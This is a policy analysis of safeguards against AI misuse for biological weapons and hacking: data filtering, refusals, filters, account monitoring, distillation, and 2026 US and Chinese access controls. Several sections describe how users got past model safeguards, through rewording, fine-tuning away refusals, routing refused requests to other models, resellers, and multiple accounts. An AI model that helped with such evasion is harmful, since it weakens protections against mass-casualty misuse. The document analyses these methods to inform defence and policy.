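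The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions tested a harmless substitute for knowledge about weapons. Multiple-choice tests can mislead too. On the original test, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent, so O'Brien and colleagues had to remove questions that a model could guess. These experiments also couldn't test a frontier model, which might use the chemistry and ordinary biology left in its data to work out some of what was missing.

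#### Evo 2

The Arc Institute removed certain viruses from the training data for its genome model, Evo 2. Nielsen expected further training to undo the effect. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that a small amount of further training on some viruses restored Evo 2's ability to model their close relatives, but helped much less with more distant ones.

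Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 contained information useful for predicting the effects of viral mutations even before retraining. One plausible reason is that viruses reproduce inside cells and use the same genetic code, so much of what a model learns from training on other organisms' DNA also applies to viruses. But even after retraining, Evo 2's predictions of these effects matched laboratory results only weakly.

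Filtering therefore seems to work better for language models than for genome models, though nobody has shown that it works for frontier models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experiments on filtering are expensive, slow and error-prone. A developer that finds a gap in its filter after months of training may have to start again.

### Refusals and filters

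Most developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This stops people who ask directly and give up when refused. More determined people can reword the request, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents might also weaken the safeguards without meaning to. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled one of the suppression methods they tested, although it didn't affect the filtered models.

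A developer that hosts its own model can add filters, which are separate AI programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A user who gets around the model's refusal still has to get past the filters. But filters can't determine a user's intentions, and they protect only the copies of the model that the developer runs.

Developers combine these safeguards because each one sometimes fails. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If attempts are independent, each one succeeds about 6.7 per cent of the time, and an attacker who made fifty would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that blocks 93 per cent of attempts therefore does little to stop a patient attacker unless something limits the number of attempts.

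### Monitoring accounts

Developers can limit attempts by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. Suppose a developer notices one in five failed attempts and bans the user each time. Someone with a 6.7 per cent chance of success per attempt then has only a 26 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned, whereas with unlimited attempts they would almost certainly succeed eventually. If the attacker can open five accounts, the chance rises to 78 per cent, so monitoring works much better when new accounts are hard to get.

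Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of all kinds. Few of these can have belonged to people planning mass murder. In a separate study of malicious cyber activity, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned over a year.

#### What Anthropic's monitoring caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biological cases that show how monitoring supplements filters. In one case, the filter blocked requests for help with a chikungunya grant proposal, and investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found an online platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May,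 but the operator returned within days.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these gave mostly clerical help and some ideas for the study's design. The filters didn't stop the project, but they limited how much Claude could contribute.

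The filters let the other three projects through. One was a grant application to study how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour. The filter didn't block it because the research had potential benefits and aimed to weaken a virus. The other two concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic says its filter allowed them by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these users were specialists working on new molecules.

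#### Why intent stayed uncertain

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and all five projects had possible peaceful uses. The bird flu research, for example, could have given early warning of a natural pandemic.

Scientists may not know the real purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Reading every message such a researcher sent to an AI would not reveal an intent to build weapons, because the researcher had no such intent.

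The suspicious behaviour was ambiguous too. One of the toxin researchers asked Claude to keep the identities of the molecules vague in progress reports. That might conceal a weapons project, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague so that rivals don't copy it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are evidence that state-linked scientists regularly evade its controls, but not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

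All five cases involved working scientists, whereas much of the argument for restriction concerns amateurs. Anthropic thinks people who openly state a malicious purpose are often unsophisticated, so a disturbed loner may be easier to catch than a state laboratory. But its report can't show how many people it failed to notice. Bengio and colleagues warn that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited and developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

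### Identity checks and trusted access

Identity checks make it harder for a banned person to return. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are if their accounts show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. These checks fail when people use stolen identities, or when a reseller passes them and then serves customers Anthropic has never checked. The account in the smallpox-family case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

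In June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models. Khawam explains that the company could not verify even something as simple as each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody.

Those two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are the clearest example of trusted access. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strict limits on biology and hacking, while Mythos 5 is for approved users who need more access. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Anthropic had already used a similar approach in Project Glasswing.

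OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the model's full cyber functions. When it announced the model, OpenAI said it would widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. It also offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to approved organisations.

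O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to give trusted users more help. A developer could train a model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users. The model's tendency to use any information it is given would then be an advantage. A thief who took the weights but not the database would get a less dangerous model.

Some evidence suggests that strict safeguards on a public model work. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. But its employees then switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American developer, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. If a developer protects only its best model, attackers may just move to the next best one.

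### Protecting weights and controlling chips

All of these safeguards except data filtering are useless against someone who has stolen the weights. To make theft harder, developers can encrypt the files, limit which employees can access them, and restrict how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. At a hundredth of that speed it takes about nine days, which gives the developer much more time to notice. This works less well against an insider who has permission to move the files, or a state that can attack many parts of the system at once.

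Chip controls limit who can train a model and, to a lesser extent, who can run one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats training, the further training of a finished model, and everyday use as separate targets for control. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, a government would have to control its use instead, which is much harder with ordinary chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose software that disables a chip in the wrong hands, but Toner doubts it would stop terrorists. She thinks it might be more useful for checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on advanced AI.

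### How a capability spreads

Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model with a dangerous ability and keeps the model private. Other people can still get the ability by training their own model as training becomes cheaper, copying the private model by distillation, stealing its weights, or waiting for somebody to publish an equally good model.

#### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper because chips improve and researchers find ways to train with less computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two consequences in their 2023 paper on compute efficiency. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model with a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that each developer gets better performance for the same money. The richest developers can therefore stay ahead even as everyone else acquires earlier abilities,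 and they will probably be the first to discover dangerous abilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that these developers should test for dangerous abilities and share what they find, while governments prepare for those abilities to become widely available.

If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log($100 million ÷ *C*) ÷ log *r* years to fall from $100 million to a smaller amount *C*. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing required falls about threefold each year. The table also includes two faster rates because the true rate is uncertain and cheaper chips lower the cost further.

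| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

A rich cult like Aum Shinrikyo could perhaps have raised $1 million for a model, though it would also have needed data and people who knew how to train one. On these figures, it would have had to wait about one and a half to four years.

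#### Distillation

Distillation can be much faster, because the copier learns from a finished model's answers. Anthropic says it disrupted unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese developers between February and September 2026. It attributes the largest campaign, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts and collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba moved to another.

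Anthropic competes with these companies, so its figures need independent confirmation. If the figures are roughly right, checks on individual accounts are a weak defence against a large company that can obtain thousands of accounts.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that distillation also spreads dangerous abilities. A model that learns to reason from a better model's answers can become more capable in biology or hacking, without the better model's safeguards, even if few of the answers concern those subjects. A filter that blocked every question about viruses would therefore not stop the copy from gaining some of the ability to answer them.

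Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which the public could use. Restricting access to a model therefore keeps dangerous users away and also denies copiers the answers they would need to train their own model.

### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. The National Law Review reports separate estimates by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

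| Estimate | Date | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models overall | About 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Two Chinese models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |

The figures vary partly because the organisations test different skills and count from different dates. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of about four months from release to release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on a major coding leaderboard in July, but that is weak evidence about other skills. None of the estimates in the table is specific to biology, where a short lag would matter most.

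They also leave out the months in which developers use a new model privately. If a company has a dangerous ability for three months before announcing it, and an open model matches it four months after the announcement, the company has had a seven-month lead but the public has had only four months' warning.

#### Why the lag is shorter than the table of costs suggests

The four-month lag is compatible with the wait of 1.7 to 4.2 years because the lag measures how soon a well-funded competitor can match the leader and publish the result, while the cost calculation estimates when a small group could train such a model itself.

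A $100 million training run would still cost about $69 million four months later if costs fall threefold a year, and about $40 million if they fall sixteenfold. A competitor that catches up in that time must therefore have a lot of money, have learned from the leader's model, or have found a cheaper method of its own. Small groups can't reliably do any of this, but they don't have to if the competitor publishes its weights, because anyone can then get the ability for the cost of running the model.

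As long as somebody keeps publishing models close to the frontier, a restriction on a given ability lasts months. It might last years if nobody published such models and nobody stole or copied the weights. The decisions of the few companies able to publish such models matter much more for misuse than the falling price of computing.

### What still works once similar weights are public

Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model as good at dangerous biology as the one an American company has restricted. The American company's safeguards would still affect its own customers, but most controls would do much less to stop a determined attacker.

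| Control | Effect once similar weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Continues if the published model was itself filtered |
| Trained refusals | Anyone who runs the model can remove them |
| Filters, monitoring and identity checks | Continue only where a company hosts the model |
| Protecting weights | Too late for this ability, but useful for stronger models |
| Chip controls | Limit how many copies a person can run, but hardly affect a single copy |
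| Screening DNA orders | Unchanged |

Hosting companies could still restrict some people's access to a published model. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most people would use a company that hosts the model and could add its own filters. But someone could also rent the chips and run a private copy, and the rental company might not know what the copy was doing. The hardware requirement will become less of an obstacle as smaller models match the abilities of larger ones.

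Filtering training data is the only safeguard inside a model that has a good chance of still working after the model is published. But one capable developer that publishes an unfiltered model can defeat the efforts of all the others.

Controls on physical supplies don't depend on which AI an attacker used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes society-wide measures as a necessary complement to technical safeguards. The argument is sound, although the Forum's members are AI companies, which might like others to share the burden.

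### What would lengthen the delay

An ability spreads by whichever route is fastest, so slowing only the other routes doesn't delay it. Suppose a competitor would publish an equivalent model after 6 months, thieves would get the weights after 18, and a small group could afford to train its own model after 31. Preventing theft alone would leave the delay at 6 months. Preventing publication alone would extend it to 18 months, and preventing both would extend it to 31.

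Given the 2026 lag between restricted models and their open equivalents, the most valuable change would therefore be to delay the publication of dangerous models. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes releasing models in stages, and opening the weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are under control. This rule would not affect most open models, but it would make little difference unless it covered the leading Chinese developers. The Chinese government has proposed new export controls on AI, as Thorbecke points out in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, and this shows that it could restrict those developers.

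Persuading open developers to filter their data might be easier than persuading them not to publish. They could keep releasing models that are good at programming and ordinary science, and filtering would add little to the cost of training. The results of *Deep Ignorance* would be worth testing on much larger models first. If they hold, a filtered model could be public for years without offering much more help with biological weapons than its users could find elsewhere. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because finding flaws in software is so similar to ordinary programming that a developer could hardly remove one skill without damaging the other.

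American developers could slow distillation by limiting how much output one customer can collect and checking large customers more carefully. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training a copy. Companies could also share information about the accounts they ban, because otherwise a copier can choose whichever model is easiest to copy. Anthropic shared such information with other developers after finding the platform that served virologists.

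Stronger security for weights would add less at present, because publication is likely to spread models faster than theft would. It would matter more if the other measures succeeded, because a model that nobody could download, distil or cheaply reproduce would be much more tempting to steal.

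## Who decides: government control of access in 2026

Every control on access requires someone to decide who gets in. In spring 2026 the developers still made that decision. Anthropic chose the fifty or so organisations that first received Mythos Preview, and it did not have to explain itself to anyone it left out. This gave one company a lot of discretion, but a hospital that Anthropic turned down could at least try OpenAI. By July, according to press reports, the White House was approving both companies' lists.

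The events in between are the best evidence so far on whether a government can restrict AI without acquiring an unchecked power. Some details come only from reporters' unnamed sources and deserve less weight than those from official documents and named people.

### The voluntary order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials and using a classified test of the models' hacking ability. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump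 signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. But that wording doesn't stop officials from requiring licences under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision, and neither can a water utility that didn't get the early access it wanted.

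The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review misses any developer that declines to take part. The review also covers only hacking, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be reviewed.

The review could also delay defenders. If only the government had a new model for a month, that would use up a quarter of a four-month head start over open-weight developers.

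Lawyers doubted from the start that companies would feel free to refuse. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that participation might be almost compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out could attract national-security scrutiny.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Since it couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

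Lutnick gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company gathered that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find several software flaws, and it had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's case comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the export order was a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused.

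In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If that is right, the suspension kept almost no capability from attackers. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

#### Whether using a model is an export

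Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department doesn't publish these letters, and has often used them to stop sales of chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that it was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

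Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet he restricted access for every foreign national. He didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

The larger legal problem is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. American law treats "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But a person who asks Fable a question sees the answer, not the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

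Commerce could reply that online access lets foreign companies copy a model through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can, with much work, reconstruct the original from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks its authority plausibly covers the weights, and arguably individual answers that contain information needed for a cyberattack. He is less sure that it covers all use of a model, because in January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access.

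Few people could test these arguments. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on challenging government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, so a court may never have to decide.

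#### How the suspension ended

The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he would let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. He said in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (quoted in Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

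Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. In a letter of 30 June seen by Bloomberg, Lutnick wrote that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Among other commitments, Anthropic said it would give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, and provide computing power for government testers.

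Most of these promises are sensible, and some continue work Anthropic was already doing. But Anthropic settled the terms of its voluntary cooperation while its two best products were off the market, and other companies would have noticed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 26 June that at the government's request his company would first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI added that it didn't think this should become "the long-term default".

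### Unpublished rules

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and the White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

Altman confirmed the government's role for GPT-5.6, and Lutnick confirmed it for Mythos 5 in his letter. Only the unnamed sources support the broader claim that the companies' partner lists had generally come to need approval. The executive order provides for joint selection, so the disagreement is over whether a company could include a partner that the White House opposed, which no company is publicly known to have tried.

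The agencies finished their review framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Three unnamed sources told Axios that the framework is classified, that a developer's staff can make only limited use of a new model during the 30-day review, and that open-source models are exempt, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If they are right, the exemption spares American open-source developers a delay that their Chinese rivals don't face. It also means that open-source releases, the only kind that nobody can reverse, go without this review. The framework was still unpublished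 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Auditors could eventually provide some of the outside scrutiny that the framework lacks, but the accord is not legally binding.

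| Step in 2026 | Legal authority | Who decided | What the public could see | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | Ownership and contract | Anthropic | Names of the launch partners | Nobody, though rivals had other models |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Presidential order; voluntary for companies | NSA director on models; companies and government on partners | The order, but not the hacking test | Nobody under the order itself |
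| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Secretary | Anthropic's statement, then a leaked letter | Anthropic could negotiate; outsiders could sue on narrow grounds |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | None given; a request | The administration and OpenAI | Altman's announcement | No known procedure |
| Review framework, August | Executive Order 14409 | Several agencies | That it exists | Unknown |
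| White House accord, 29 September | None; voluntary | The president and six companies | Its general terms | Nobody can enforce it |

### The case for acting fast and in secret

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If officials describe a bypass before the developer has blocked it, they teach it to attackers. The agencies that warned about AI's cryptographic discoveries in December withheld the details for a similar reason. Publishing the NSA's hacking test would let a developer train a model to look harmless on it, and might reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about.

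Speed is also valuable because a working bypass can spread online in hours, while the ordinary US process of publishing a draft regulation and inviting comments takes months. The government could stop the use of Fable in one evening because Anthropic ran it on its own service. If Fable had been as dangerous as Sacks said, waiting for a public consultation would have been reckless.

These arguments justify hiding the technique and the test questions for a while, but not hiding the legal basis or the rule a company is supposed to follow. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick's letter didn't mention cybersecurity, so keeping it secret didn't withhold anything useful to an attacker. It only kept the public from seeing how poorly the letter's stated grounds matched the reported danger.

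### Favouritism and the advantage of large firms

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict, as the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year and the company had sued. When the suspension came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills.

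The decision could have an innocent explanation. Amazon's report was about Fable, and perhaps nobody had brought officials a similar report about a competitor. Officials might also have reasonably worried more about a version of Mythos, the most capable hacking model then known. But outsiders can't tell whether officials acted for these reasons or out of a grudge, because there was no published standard to compare the decision with. Without one, even an honest official can't prove that he treated everyone alike.

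Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large developers have seen the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A company that knows the threshold can test its model during training and plan its release around a 30-day review, but a newcomer may not find out that its model qualifies until it has promised the model to customers. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

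In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it prevented a company from sharing a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. If American companies could no longer share unreleased models with the Institute, one of the few capable outside examiners, it would have to wait for the public version.

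Under a formal licensing system, somebody would at least have to issue licences, and an applicant could point to a refusal. Under an informal system, a company can end up waiting a month because an official asked it to, and both can truthfully say afterwards that the delay was voluntary.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October, the Chinese government published its own proposal for controlling the spread of AI. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The government would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

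For large models, a licence would cover the weights and the private knowledge behind them, such as source code and training methods. ChinaTalk (2026) explains that a model would qualify in any one of these ways:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four recent Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
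- It ranks among the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, number of requests or safety. The draft doesn't name the ranking body.

The bans cover more specific technologies, such as software that uses AI to generate and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities", among others, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). American officials share this concern. But the catalogue also covers solar panels and memory chips, and ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of intellectual property.

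The thresholds fit that reading. The two-trillion-parameter threshold measures size, and a smaller model could be more dangerous. A developer could also stay just below it. It won't remain selective for long, since Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters.

#### Online services and open weights

The proposal excludes model services, so a foreigner who sends questions to a Chinese model over the internet would not generally be receiving an export. Handing over the weights or installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export. The US government took nearly the opposite approach in June, when it treated foreigners' use of a model on Anthropic's own computers as needing an export licence.

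The ministry also says that the rules don't cover technology already in the public domain, and that open-source exports would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. If the licences are automatic, companies like Moonshot could keep publishing weights much as before, and the rules would do little to slow the spread of dangerous abilities. But the ministry would know about each release in advance, and it could later stop granting some licences automatically. If it did, American companies would gain a longer lead but have no say in how long it lasted.

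ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. It might therefore speed up such releases in the short run.

#### Not yet final

The comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal whose scope was unsettled. Jincheng Tongda & Neal had warned companies not to rely on the promised exemptions until the ministry issued final rules.

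Under the part already in force, exporters have had to register since 16 October before they sell any listed technology abroad, license its use there, or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can extend the requirement to other cases by notice. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, so developers may already have to report open releases.

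The Chinese government did better than the American one at publishing its rules. It released a draft with numerical thresholds and invited comments, while the White House has released no threshold. But China imposed registration before anyone could comment, and "top ten on some measure" could cover almost any successful model, so officials can keep a great deal of discretion even though the rule is public.

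### Proposals in Congress

Several American bills would replace part of this discretion with law, but none had passed by the end of November. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it learns of a serious incident. Another bill would require some models to be evaluated before deployment.

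The FRONTIER Act may change the most. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

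Anthropic also supports giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments, though it has more reason than any other company to resent that power. On the day it switched Fable off, it repeated that the government should have this power, exercised through a process set out in law. A few days earlier, Amodei had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The midterm elections gave Democrats a majority in both houses from January. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new House caucus on AI safety. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Trump could also veto a law that limited his discretion. With 56 senators and about 259 representatives, the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

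The Remote Access Security Act would settle the argument over whether online access can count as an export, which would give the next Commerce Secretary to send such a letter firmer legal authority. But it would not make the government more accountable unless Congress also required the Secretary to give reasons and allowed appeals.

### Signs of an accountable restriction

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release. She asks whether the review is a process with published thresholds and deadlines, or simply the officials' right to decide as they like. American rules on encryption used to state which key lengths needed a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. The same could be done for AI. These features would help an outsider judge a restriction:

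- A company can find out in advance which models and abilities the rule covers. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily people can use it and how easily they can find it. Officials would need to check it independently, since companies have an interest in mild ratings.
- Officials give written reasons that match the law they invoke. A rule about foreign military intelligence is a poor basis for an order about a software bypass.
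- Models with the same dangerous ability get the same treatment, whoever made them. If Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 could do what alarmed the government about Fable, officials should have to explain why they restricted only Fable.
- Organisations that want early access can read the criteria and ask why they were refused. This should apply whether a company or the government makes the choice.
- The restriction expires on a fixed date unless officials renew it with current evidence.
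- Somebody who did not make the decision, and doesn't answer to the person who did, can overturn it within days.

The last of these is the hardest to arrange when the evidence is secret, but a judge or examiner with a security clearance could hear both sides in private. The review wouldn't have to slow an emergency order, because it can come afterwards. Suppose the government acts on ten alarms a year, nine of them false, and each suspension costs users $50 million a day. The false alarms cost $8.1 billion if every suspension lasts 18 days, but $1.35 billion if an examiner lifts the mistaken ones after three. In both cases, the government acts on the real alarm on the first evening. The examiner would need enough technical help to recognise the real alarm, since lifting that suspension after three days could do more harm than all the false alarms together.
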